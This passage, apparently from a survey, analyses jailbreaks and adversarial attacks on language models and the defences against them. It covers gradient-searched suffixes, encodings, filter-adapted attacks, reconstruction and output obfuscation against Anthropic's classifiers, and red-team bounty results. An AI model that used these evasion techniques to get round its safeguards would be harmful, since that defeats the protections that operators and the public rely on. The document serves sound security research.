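Qi and colleagues also tried the same thing with 32 tokens of text instead of the picture. The search took about 12 times as much computing and worked less well. For violence and crime, the text lowered the model's compliance from 50.1% to 24.0%. One likely reason is that there are far more possible pictures (about 10^362,507) than texts of that length (at most 10^128). The researchers warned that a better method of searching text might narrow the gap.

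### A jailbreak made by searching for words

A better search appeared within weeks. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, left the attacker's request unchanged and added a suffix of 20 tokens, which typically looks like gibberish. In the shop, the request might be "What is the staff discount code?", and the attacker would want the reply to open with "Sure, here is the staff discount code". The search looks for the suffix that minimises

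L = −log p(desired opening | request + suffix).

The desired opening repeats the request because a search that aimed only for the word "Sure" could succeed with a suffix that changed the subject, for example by asking for a joke instead.

In each round of the search, the program first uses the gradient to estimate, for each of the 20 positions, which 256 replacement tokens would lower L most. That gives 5,120 possible replacements. The estimates are rough because swapping a whole token is not a small step, so the program then picks 512 of the replacements at random, runs the model on each and keeps the one that lowers L most. After 500 rounds it has tried 256,000 versions of the prompt. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, was almost identical but chose the position before it tested any replacements. On Llama 2, this change raised the success rate from 35% to 84% when a suffix built from 25 requests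 was tested on 100 new ones.

The suffixes also transferred to commercial models that the researchers could not see inside. They built three suffixes on small open models, joined them to make a fourth, and counted a request as answered if any of the four worked. On 388 new requests, the success rate was 86.6% for GPT-3.5, 66.0% for PaLM 2, 47.9% for an early Claude model, 46.9% for GPT-4 and 2.1% for Claude 2. Without a suffix, no model answered more than 8% of the requests. The figures are not fully comparable because PaLM 2 had eight chances to answer each prompt. Transfer improved during the first half of the search for a suffix and then declined, as the suffix became too closely fitted to the models used to build it.

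The method of judging whether an attack succeeded adds more uncertainty. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) adopted the procedure of Zou and colleagues and counts an attack as failed if the reply contains any of 29 listed phrases, including "illegal" and "Hello!". A full answer that also warned that the act was illegal would therefore count as a refusal.

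One of the researchers also took the requests that GPT-3.5 had still refused and spent up to 30 seconds rewording each. Nearly all of the reworded requests then worked with the suffix attached. Such an attack combines automated search with human judgment about what sounds innocent, so classifying it by method alone would be arbitrary.

### Encodings and small changes that make classifiers err

Encoding can also serve the goal of an adversarial perturbation. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) added invisible characters, look-alike letters and control characters to texts so that a reader would not notice the changes on the screen. They measured the size of the change by the number of additions. One addition was enough to make vulnerable models perform much worse, and three could make most of them useless. Against a detector of abusive comments, this is evasion by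 encoding. An attacker who targets a translation program has no filter to get past and just wants a wrong translation.

Shill and Nandi's invisible characters are a similar case. They made one detector flag nearly all human texts, so someone could use them to make an honest writer look like a cheat. The texts contained nothing forbidden, so the characters were not hiding forbidden content from the detector.

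The overlap also runs the other way. Services that look for known illegal images often compare short fingerprints called perceptual hashes, which change little when someone resizes or compresses a picture. The service flags an upload if its hash differs from a listed one in at most T bits. To avoid a match, the attacker looks for a small change δ such that

distance(h(x + δ), h(x)) > T,

where h(x) is the hash of picture *x*. Jain, Crețu and de Montjoye (2022), in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, tried this on ordinary photographs and succeeded with more than 99.9% of them. The service could raise T, but it would then flag more unrelated pictures.

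This attack counts as both a perturbation and an encoding. It is a perturbation because the change is small and the matching program gives a wrong answer, as with the broken jug. It is also an encoding because the filter passes content it should block and the recipient can still see what the picture shows, as with M-A-P-L-E.

### Method and goal as separate questions

The table sorts these attacks, and some from earlier experiments, by how the attacker alters the input and what the attacker wants.

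| How the input changes | Goal: a wrong answer from a classifier | Goal: content past a filter | Goal: forbidden output from a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many small numerical changes | The photograph of the broken jug | A known picture that no longer matches its hash (Jain and colleagues) | One picture for many requests (Qi and colleagues) |
| Words or tokens found by search | Word changes that alter the verdict on a film review | Keywords added to malicious PDF files (Biggio and colleagues) | A suffix after the request (Zou and colleagues) |
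| The same text written differently | Invisible characters in human writing (Shill and Nandi) | M-A-P-L-E in a product review | A request in Base64 (Wei and colleagues) |
| Ordinary language | Synonyms that hide machine authorship (Shill and Nandi) | "It goes well on pancakes" | A request for the code as part of a role-play |

Every cell has an example, so an attack's method and goal are separate. "Jailbreak" is the name of the last column. "Adversarial perturbation" usually refers to the top left cell, and "evasion by encoding" to the middle cell of the third row.

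An attack's goal determines how to measure its success. Qi and colleagues used a standard method for attacking image classifiers, but they had to judge success by reading the model's replies instead of comparing two labels, and their figures have the same weaknesses as other jailbreak results.

Whether the change must be small depends on who has to be deceived. Carlini and colleagues distinguish a malicious user, who doesn't need stealth, from a malicious third party who plants material for an honest user's model to read. A customer who attacks the shop's assistant can upload a square of coloured noise. Someone who posts an altered photograph of a teapot, hoping other customers will show it to the assistant, needs it to still look like a teapot. The second attack is also a prompt injection, and it is reasonable to assume a limit on the change, such as 16/255.

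### Perplexity checks against each method

If an attack's method is separate from its goal, a defence designed for one method may work whatever the goal, but may not stop other methods with the same goal. Experiments with perplexity checks largely support this. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, and a suffix of random-looking tokens is very improbable.

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, built a simple check of this kind from a collection of a trillion tokens. They counted how often each token follows each other token, which gives a probability P for every pair. A window of eight tokens contains seven pairs, and its perplexity is

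(1/P₁ × 1/P₂ × … × 1/P₇)^(1/7).

The filter blocks a prompt if the perplexity of any window exceeds 38,276, a threshold that lets 99.9% of ordinary text through. If every pair in a window has a probability of one in 100,000, the perplexity is 100,000 and the filter blocks the prompt. But perplexity is an average, so an attacker can offset a rare pair with common ones. If one pair has a probability of one in a billion and the other six each have a probability of one in a hundred, the perplexity is the seventh root of 10^9 × 10^12, or 1,000, and the window passes.

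The filter stopped the original suffix attacks almost completely. The researchers then adapted the attacks to accept only replacement tokens that would pass the filter. Averaged over ten open models, Zou and colleagues' method succeeded 28% of the time without the filter, and the adapted version succeeded 24% of the time with it. A stronger attack puts a hand-written template around the request and changes a suffix at random, keeping the changes that help. Its average success rate fell from 89% to 82%. The filter helped most on one Llama 2 model, where the success rate of this random search fell from 82% to 63%.

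*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* had earlier reported low success rates for adapted attacks on this kind of filter. Boreiko and colleagues argue that those attacks were too weak and gave a false sense of security. Weak attacks had also made defences for image classifiers seem more secure than they were.

PAIR, an attack in which a language model rewrites the request in fluent English, succeeded 13% of the time with or without the filter, because its prompts already looked like ordinary text. Encoded prompts look unusual, but Yang and colleagues' test of such a filter showed that many harmless prompts do too. A perplexity check on text also can't detect an altered picture, since the request that accompanies it may be normal.

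### Averaging over altered copies

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) includes SmoothLLM among defences against jailbreaks. SmoothLLM borrows an idea from image classification. It makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some of the characters in each (10%, for example), and runs the model on all of them. It then returns a reply that agrees with the majority, so if most copies lead to a refusal, the user gets a refusal.

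How well the method works depends on how fragile the attack is. Suppose a suffix still works in 20% of altered copies, and the copies are independent. With five copies, the attacker needs at least three successes, which has a probability of about 6%. Now suppose the customer asks for the discount code in a role-play, which a few typing errors hardly affect, and this works in 90% of copies. The probability of a majority is then about 99%, so voting makes this attack slightly more reliable.

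Published results match the arithmetic. The 2023 SmoothLLM paper reported that the defense cut the success rate of Zou and colleagues' suffixes to below 1% on several models, but helped much less against PAIR. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the defense has to run the model several times for every prompt and may make the answers worse. Random character changes could also corrupt a Base64 message, but they would corrupt a harmless order number too.

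For pictures, Qi and colleagues tested a related defence called DiffPure, which adds random noise to the picture, then cleans it up with an image generator. With an ordinary picture, 34.8% of MiniGPT-4's replies to the provocative prompts were toxic. An altered picture with a limit of 64/255 raised this to 67.2%, and the defence lowered it to 29.9–39.3%, depending on the amount of noise. With the smaller limit of 16/255, the rate was 53.6% without the defence and 37.5–49.8% with it. At best, the defence removes the picture's influence, so the model still answers as many harmful requests as it would have anyway.

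Nobody adapted the attack to DiffPure in that experiment. The researchers say a more careful attacker might get round DiffPure, as Athalye and colleagues did with earlier defences that randomly alter images.

### Adversarial training outside image classification

Adversarial training is the most trusted defence for image classifiers, but Qi and colleagues give three reasons why it is hard to apply to jailbreaks that use pictures. It takes a great deal of computation for large models. It was designed for models that choose from a fixed list of labels, whereas a language model can give endlessly many answers. It also assumes that the attacker changes the picture only slightly, and a malicious user can ignore that limit. Vassilev and colleagues add that the computation may become prohibitive for models that accept several kinds of input, because attackers can alter a picture and a text together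 and the training would have to cover the combinations.

Developers can train on suffixes instead. In *HarmBench* (2024), Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model against suffixes that a program kept updating during training. The model resisted suffix attacks much better than Llama 2, but the benefit was smallest for attacks unlike those in its training, including PAIR.

The tests by Boreiko and colleagues suggest that resistance may not even carry over from one kind of suffix to another:

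| Model | Gradient-based suffix | Template with a random-search suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 70% | 98% |
| Llama 2 7B | 36% | 82% |
| Llama 3 8B | 9% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 97% |

These are success rates without the perplexity filter. The second attack, which also searches for a suffix but adds a persuasive template, worked on nearly every request, so the later Llama models look much safer only when judged by the first attack. The first attack may have worked less often on them because Meta trained them on gradient-based suffixes, or because its search suits them less well, but the table can't show which.

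A defence can instead target the attacker's goal. A filter that checks the model's answer for instructions for a crime can block them whether the attacker used a picture, a suffix or a story, unless the attacker also gets the model to disguise its answer. But the filter doesn't help the shop when a customer sends an altered photograph of a jug, because "intact" is an acceptable output.

### The NIST taxonomy

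NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, first divides AI systems into predictive ones, which assign labels or estimate numbers, and generative ones, which produce text or images. It then classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, abilities and knowledge. It lists evasion attacks under predictive systems, as violations of a system's integrity. For generative systems, it adds another goal, misuse, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on a system's outputs. Jailbreaks are listed under misuse as a kind of "direct prompting attack", in which the attacker is the user.

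Encoding has no category of its own, and similar tricks appear in different places:

| Attack | Where NIST puts it |
|---|---|
| An altered photograph that a classifier mislabels | Evasion (predictive AI) |
| A suffix found by search | Direct prompting, among optimisation-based attacks (generative AI) |
| A request in Base64, Morse code or Pig Latin | Direct prompting, among attacks that use mismatched generalisation (generative AI) |
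| Base64 instructions hidden in a document that a model reads | Indirect prompt injection (generative AI) |
| A forbidden word drawn in keyboard characters and sent to a chatbot | Evasion (predictive AI) |

The attack in the last row, known as ASCII art, gets a chatbot to give information that it would withhold if the user typed the word normally. By NIST's own definitions, that is a jailbreak of a generative system, but Vassilev and colleagues present it as an adversarial example in text because the two prompts mean the same thing and the model should have treated them alike. That is a fair description of the method, but they put Base64 in a different category even though it also preserves the meaning of a request.

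The division between predictive and generative systems also makes attacks on filters hard to classify. According to the taxonomy, people use generative models for predictive tasks too. If the shop replaced its word search with a language model that answers "block" or "pass", a review containing MАPLE with a Cyrillic А could count as an evasion attack because the task is classification, or as a direct prompting attack because the model is generative. A developer who wants to know about disguised text would have to read both halves of the taxonomy.

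In other respects the scheme handles overlap well. It lists some techniques under several goals, and it notes that attackers can find jailbreaks with the same kind of gradient search they use on image classifiers. The current edition dates from March 2025. NIST's web page for the report by Vassilev and colleagues has carried a notice since June 2025 of an error on one page of the index of attacks, but it lists no newer edition.

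### MITRE ATLAS, the OWASP list and the EU AI Act

MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, run by the US non-profit MITRE. It sorts techniques by tactic, meaning their purpose at some stage of an intrusion. In its 2025 versions, evading an AI model, jailbreaking a language model and obfuscating a prompt are three separate techniques, so the catalogue comes closer than NIST's to giving encoding its own entry. But all three appear under the tactic "defense evasion", where "evasion" has yet another meaning and covers anything that helps an intruder avoid detection or get past a safeguard.

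The non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes a list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. The 2025 edition ranks prompt injection first and treats jailbreaking as a form of it. Its examples of prompt injection include a meaningless suffix and instructions written in Base64 or several languages. This broad category suits the builder of the shop's assistant, who has to handle all these attacks at the same text box. It is less helpful for deciding who needs protection, because it groups a customer who wants the discount code with a stranger whose web page hijacks a customer's assistant. The list does not cover attacks on the shop's photograph classifier.

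Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to take measures where appropriate against several kinds of attack. These include "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the article also calls adversarial examples or model evasion. An altered photograph clearly qualifies. A jailbreak is harder to place, because a model that reveals MAPLE has given an accurate answer, though one could argue that complying was the mistake. The article also requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who try to alter a system's use or outputs. This could cover some jailbreaks, but it is debatable whether a paying customer is an unauthorised third party.

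An amendment to the Act postponed providers' duties for high-risk systems, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in areas that the Act lists, such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

### Classifying attacks by the weakness they exploit

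Some researchers classify attacks by why the model fails. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* keeps Wei and colleagues' two explanations, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, and adds a third, lack of robustness. Here, safety training did cover the harmful request, but too thinly, so a small change in wording can still get the model to answer. Attacks that exploit more than one weakness go into a fourth, mixed category.

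In this scheme, a Base64 request exploits mismatched generalisation, and an adversarial suffix fits best under lack of robustness. But companies seldom publish their training data, so an outsider's choice of category is a hypothesis that still needs testing.

Pfau's short online comment *A frame for thinking about adversarial attacks vs jailbreaks* instead divides attacks into "cognition attacks" and "generalization attacks". Cognition attacks use an unusual input to make a model's normally useful mechanisms combine in a harmful way. Pfau's examples include both suffixes and Base64. Generalization attacks exploit situations where training left unclear what the model should do, as when a user says that someone will be killed unless the model helps with a crime. Pfau expects filters and automatic rewording to help with many cognition attacks but not with generalization attacks, and expects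 the latter to decline steadily as developers train on more data.

The evidence on filters partly supports Pfau's prediction. The perplexity check stopped ordinary suffixes and had no effect on PAIR's fluent requests. But suffixes adapted to the check kept most of their success rate, so the prediction holds better for attackers who don't know about the filter.

The two schemes disagree about Base64, and this affects which defence to choose. If Base64 works because safety training left it out, training on encoded requests should fix the problem. If it works because of how the model processes unusual inputs, decoding the text before the model sees it is safer. Yang and colleagues' retrained filter does not show which explanation is right, because it may have learned only to flag anything that looks encoded. A better experiment would train a model to refuse harmful requests in some codes, then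 test it on harmful and harmless requests in codes it can decode but never saw in safety training.

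## Human red teams against filtered language models

Many commercial chatbots combine safety training with filters, so an attacker has to get a forbidden answer out of the model and then past the filters. Some companies test the whole system by paying people to break it. In a bug bounty, a company rewards outsiders for each weakness they report, and several bounties now cover jailbreaks.

A fixed benchmark tests a system only against attacks that somebody has already written down. Programs can adapt too, but Franco's tree search stopped after three rounds. A person can spend weeks on one system, work out which component blocked an attack and change only the part that triggered it. The crockery shop's customer did this by suggesting the hyphens. Zhu and colleagues took most of their 28 jailbreaks from experienced red-teamers, including people in Anthropic's bounty programme and at government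 institutes in the UK and the US. Some of these jailbreaks combine several techniques.

### Why the bounties ask for a universal jailbreak

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the filters that Anthropic built to block questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their main concern was the universal jailbreak, one strategy that works on most forbidden questions in a subject area. An untrained person trying to make such a weapon would need help with nearly every step. The help would also have to be detailed and reliable, because this person could not spot the model's mistakes.

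Suppose a process has ten steps and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a full answer for each. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use a similar model, which they call illustrative, and take the 60% from their most successful red-teamer. The model probably overstates how well the filters work, since an attacker can retry a failed step or look it up elsewhere. It also doesn't apply to the shop, which has only one secret to protect.

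### Written rules, synthetic examples and two filters

The "constitution" in the name is a list of rules, in ordinary language, for what the filters should allow and block. For example, it allows a recipe for mustard but not one for mustard gas. The permitted categories matter as much as the forbidden ones, because without them the filters block too many harmless requests.

A language model without refusal training writes requests in every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Programs translate and paraphrase these texts or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and another model generates new attacks. The researchers add harmless requests collected from contractors and train the filters on the whole set. When a new threat appears, they can change the rules and produce new examples without waiting for people to write them.

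The input filter reads the user's prompt. Its training also teaches it to block attempts to agree on a code with the model. The output filter estimates after every token how likely it is that the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer once the estimate passes a threshold. Users can therefore watch the answer appear, but the system can't take back what it has already shown. To reflect this, the training moves gradually from the current score to the highest score so far:

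p_t = (1 − ω)·s_t + ω·max(s_1, …, s_t).

Here s_t is the filter's score after token *t*, and ω rises from 0 to 1 during training. Using the maximum from the start can make training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token then influences the filter's weights.

### The trials of 2025

Through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype. About 183 actively took part over two months. They knew how the system was built and tried to get it to answer ten forbidden questions. A successful report could earn up to $15,000. A language model graded each answer against a list of key points taken from an unguarded model's answers. An answer passed if it scored at least half the unguarded model's average score.

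The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and sent in 113 reports. No report answered all ten questions with half the detail the unguarded model gave, though nine answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five, and the best participant answered six across all their reports.

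The prototype would also have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The trial showed that a very strict filter can withstand a lot of effort, but not that a usable one can. The grader had weaknesses too. Many of the best reports relied on rewording a question until it looked innocent, or on drawing out very long answers that gained points through their length.

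A software error caused an apparent universal jailbreak in one report. The system sent up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had flagged an answer. A benchmark that tested only the filter's decisions would have missed this error, because the filter had flagged the answer correctly.

Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, which blocked over 95% of a set of automated attacks and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was too small an increase to be statistically significant.

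In February 2025 Anthropic opened a demonstration to the public, with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's web page on the demonstration, the 339 participants who passed at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on it in total. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two days, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline universal. The most successful strategies included ciphers, role-play, replacing harmful words with harmless ones, and prompt injection.

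Anthropic points out that the demonstration was easier than a real attack because participants learned immediately from an automated grader whether an answer was good enough, and because the company left the filters unchanged all week, when in normal operation it could have repaired them. A real attacker, however, has more than a week.

### Two weaknesses of separate filters

Further testing exposed two general ways around the pair of filters. Cunningham and colleagues describe both in their January 2026 paper. In a reconstruction attack, the user splits a request into harmless-looking parts and scatters them through a longer text for the model to put back together, so the input filter receives only the separate parts. In output obfuscation, the user gets the model to disguise its answer, sometimes as a metaphor like the hint about pancakes. The output filter can't interpret the disguised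 answer because it doesn't receive the request.

Both attacks are jailbreaks that depend on evasion by encoding. How much they reduce accuracy varies so widely that Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find versions that reduce it less.

### Judging the request and the answer together

An exchange classifier replaces the separate input and output filters. It reads the prompt first, then checks each new batch of tokens together with the prompt as the model writes. This exposes disguised answers, because the classifier can also read the instruction that set up the disguise. It also helps against reconstruction, because the model often reassembles the scattered request in its reply, in a form that resembles the ciphers the classifier has learned to block. The researchers built it without a new training method, by giving their input filter the model's answers as well as the prompts.

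To compare the designs, the researchers set both to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and offered bounties for attacks on each. They counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Red-teamers found 13 in 695,000 queries to the old design and 2 in 226,000 to the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 got all eight questions answered, and their finders reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. Only one attack on the exchange classifier got all eight answered, and it took 100 hours.

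The rate per query fell by about half, but the counts are small. If both designs were equally weak and every query had the same chance of success, a split at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur about one time in four. The longer search time and the clear reason why the design should work make the improvement more credible than the counts alone do. The two filters also guarded different Claude models, though the researchers think this made little difference.

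### Passing suspicious cases to a stronger filter

The exchange classifier needed 50% more computing than the old pair, because a larger model now had to check every answer. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this by first running a filter that needs less computing. The filter checks all traffic and passes about 10% to the second stage, which decides whether to block it. A false alarm in the first stage uses some extra computing but doesn't cause a refusal, so that stage's threshold can be set low enough to catch nearly all attacks.

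If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the first uses about a third of a unit. The average is 0.33 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43 units per exchange, and the first stage accounts for about 77% of it. Combined with newer models and more efficient software, the two-stage arrangement used less than a fifth as much compute as the single exchange classifier.

Participants in the bounty found five serious vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as before, and no attack that got the system to answer all eight questions in enough detail. However, expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks in this system. They needed substantial effort and automated tools, but their success shows how much a bounty's failure to find a universal jailbreak depends on who takes part.

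### A probe of the model's internal activations

Most of the remaining computation was in the first stage, so the researchers replaced that stage with a probe like the ones used to test filters on encoded requests. They trained it on activations, the internal values that the guarded model computes anyway as it writes, so it adds very little computation. The probe converts a weighted sum of these values into a probability that the exchange is harmful. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, the researchers estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate filter with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

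Training the probe is awkward because each example has only one label, while the probe has to give a score at every token. An exchange may open with harmless small talk and end with dangerous instructions, and the probe shouldn't learn to flag the small talk. The researchers therefore average its raw score over 16 tokens, so that one odd word can't trigger a block, and weight the error at token *t* by

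w_t = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_s),

where z_t is the averaged score and the sum runs over the tokens in the exchange. A token that scores 3 counts about 20 times as much as one that scores 0. In a harmful exchange, training then concentrates on the passage that already looks worst. In a harmless one, it concentrates on the likeliest false alarm.

In the final system the probe watches every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate exchange classifier. The decision on those cases depends on a combined score:

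0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier.

If the system blocked every score above zero, it would block a disguised request that scored 3 with the probe and −1 with the classifier, because the combined score would be 1.65 − 0.45 = 1.2. Combining the two helps because they tend to make different mistakes. Two separate filters made more similar mistakes. On its own, the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate filters did.

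Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that internal activations are also much harder for an attacker to manipulate than the model's output. That is plausible for outsiders, who can't see the activations. It would be less plausible if an attacker obtained the model, since researchers with full access to image classifiers have made internal values look normal. The bounty did not test that case because participants had only the ordinary interface.

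### Results for the four designs

| | Old pair of filters | Exchange classifier | Two stages | Final system with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Red-team queries | 695,000 | 226,000 | 569,000 | 198,000 |
| Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | 1.87 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| Computing cost, old pair = 100 | 100 | 150 | 27.8 | 3.5 |
| Share of production traffic refused | 0.073% | 0.038% | 0.036% | 0.050% |

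Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours testing the final system. The one serious vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and no attack got the model to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The filters add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

The 87% drop that Anthropic reports, from 0.38% for the 2025 system to 0.05% for the final one, compares two different measures. The first is the rise in refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and the second is the share of traffic that the filters flagged during a month's trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the old design and adjusted its thresholds, it refused only 0.073%. Most of the drop therefore came before the exchange classifier and the probe were added, and the two intermediate designs refused even less than the final one. The later steps most clearly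 reduced the cost of running the filters, which matters because a company has to run them on everything.

### Tests by government institutes and other organisations

The UK government's AI Security Institute has its own red team and tests the safeguards of several companies. According to the government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time its red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. Every system the institute tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass.

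In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. That spring its red team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Unlike bounty hunters, the specialists on such a team work full time and apply what they learn from one company's system to the next.

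In July 2026, the research non-profit FAR.AI compared four companies' models under equal conditions. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a program that combines known jailbreak techniques and sends several hundred thousand prompts. FAR.AI compared the models by estimating the cost of finding an attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every subject tested, and jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro also cost under $300. The program found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost over $14,000.

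These prices assume an attacker who puts in little effort and has FAR.AI's tools. For some models, expertise raised the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold, so the figures are better for comparing models than for predicting what a skilled attacker would spend. The wide gap between models fits what Xander Davies, who leads the UK red team, says in *State of Jailbreaks*. He attributes better resistance to investment in safeguards and finds it only weakly related to a model's general ability, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation (R² = 0.097).

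Paid contests have moved on to AI agents, which act on a user's behalf as well as answering questions. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prizes for ways to jailbreak leading companies' models. An earlier exercise on agents by Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute found 62,000 vulnerabilities. That total can't be compared with Anthropic's 13 or 2 without the number of attempts, and the exercises may have counted different things.

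### How effort, rules and questions shape the result

A trial with no successful attacks sets only a rough upper limit on how common such attacks are. If people found universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate, finding none in 1,736 hours would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a rate as high as one every 580 hours. At that rate, a hundred people working six hours each could expect to find one. The actual rate isn't constant, because a specialist with good tools may need far less time and most participants may never succeed.

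The results also depend on the choice of questions. In the first bounty, only four reports got the hardest question answered, while more than 30 did so for the easiest. Before testing the two-stage system, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards, paying more for universal attacks and less for those that answered fewer questions. Both changes make sense for finding the most dangerous attacks, but they weaken the comparison across the table, because participants may have stopped pursuing partial attacks that would previously have counted as serious vulnerabilities.

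The wording of the instructions can affect a trial's results. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) rewrote instructions from five real exercises into 45 versions and gave each to the same attacking model, which made 22,500 attacks on five target models. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples and less often when they defined the harm. Very general and very specific descriptions of the risk both worked better than intermediate ones. Because the attacker was a language model, the size of the effect on people remains unknown. Still, the result is a good reason to publish the instructions along with the success rate.

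A bounty for universal jailbreaks can also miss narrower ones that matter. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, nobody had found a universal jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 when it came out in 2026, yet a government order took the model offline because of a narrower technique. Anthropic described this technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and said that other widely available models could do the same. A new filter blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless programming requests.

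Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks in cybersecurity. One of its four measures is breadth, which the bounties reward. The others are how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily others can discover it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating, however many questions it works on.

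## What attackers do to systems in use

A bounty pays most for an attack that works on every question, but someone who attacks a system for profit can stop at the first trick that works. That trick may be much cruder than those in research papers. The longest record of such attacks comes from email.

### Spammers and learning filters

A learning spam filter counts how often each word has appeared in past spam and legitimate mail. In a simple version, each word in a new message multiplies the odds that the message is spam by the word's frequency in spam divided by its frequency in legitimate mail. If the odds start even and an advertisement contains three words that are each ten times as common in spam as in legitimate mail, the odds rise to 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 to 1. The spammer then adds ten words that are each half as common in spam as in legitimate mail. These divide the odds by 2^10 =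 1,024, so the odds are about even again, although the wording of the advertisement has not changed.

Disguising the suspicious words also works. If the spammer writes "pr1ze" for "prize", a filter that was not trained on "pr1ze" has no count for it, so the word no longer raises the odds that the message is spam. Both the added words, which are a kind of perturbation, and the disguised word, which is an encoding, help the same message get past the same filter.

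At the MIT Spam Conference in January 2004, John Graham-Cumming showed how to use one learning spam filter to find words that would get a message past another. In the same year, Dalvi and colleagues noted that adding "good words" could defeat linear filters, and analysed the contest between spammers and filters as a game in which each side chooses its best response to the other. In 2005, Lowd and Meek found that adding 150 words or fewer got half of the blocked spam past each of two filters, even when the sender had no feedback from them. A sender who could test messages against the filter needed only 30 words.

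The filter has an advantage because it can learn from the last attack. Once users report messages containing "pr1ze", that spelling becomes stronger evidence of spam than "prize", because honest people rarely write it. Gilmer and colleagues stress that a defender who can retrain after seeing an attack has a far easier task than one who must withstand every future attack in advance, as most laboratory tests of perturbation defences require. They praise an older filter designed to recognise misspelt spam words. It still made mistakes in the worst case, but it countered a trick that spammers were using at the time.

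Some spammers then put their text into pictures, and around 2007 they began adding noise to stop text-recognition software from reading it. They made these pictures from scratch, so there was no original to measure a change against, and the limit ε did not apply.

### Phishing pages

A phishing page imitates a company's login page to steal passwords. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, looked for adversarial examples among pages that a commercial phishing detector had examined in July 2022. The detector combines several image classifiers, which check logos, layout and login forms, and sends pages it cannot classify with confidence to human analysts. There were 9,174 such pages among those imitating the 40 most targeted websites. Two of the researchers went through these by eye and stopped after looking at 4,600, when they had found 100 that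 might be deliberate attempts to confuse the detector.

The attackers' methods were simple, and many pages used more than one. The most common were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring its logo (23) and cropping (20). Some pages left out the name or the logo, stretched the logo, or put a pattern behind it. Six changed the words around the login box, such as by writing "Passwrd". Only three masked part of the picture. Phishers have used such tricks against text-recognition software for decades.

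Vassilev and colleagues summarise the study as showing that attackers do not use optimisation, meaning a mathematical search for the best change. Apruzzese and colleagues consider such a search unlikely but say that nobody can tell for certain from a finished page how it was made. They also chose the 100 pages from cases the detector was uncertain about. Gradient attacks often make a classifier confidently wrong, and a page that the detector confidently passed as harmless would not have been among those cases. The 100 pages therefore show which tricks leave the detector in doubt, but may leave out the ones that fool it completely. The figure of 100 in 4,600 is also not an estimate of how common evasion is among all phishing pages.

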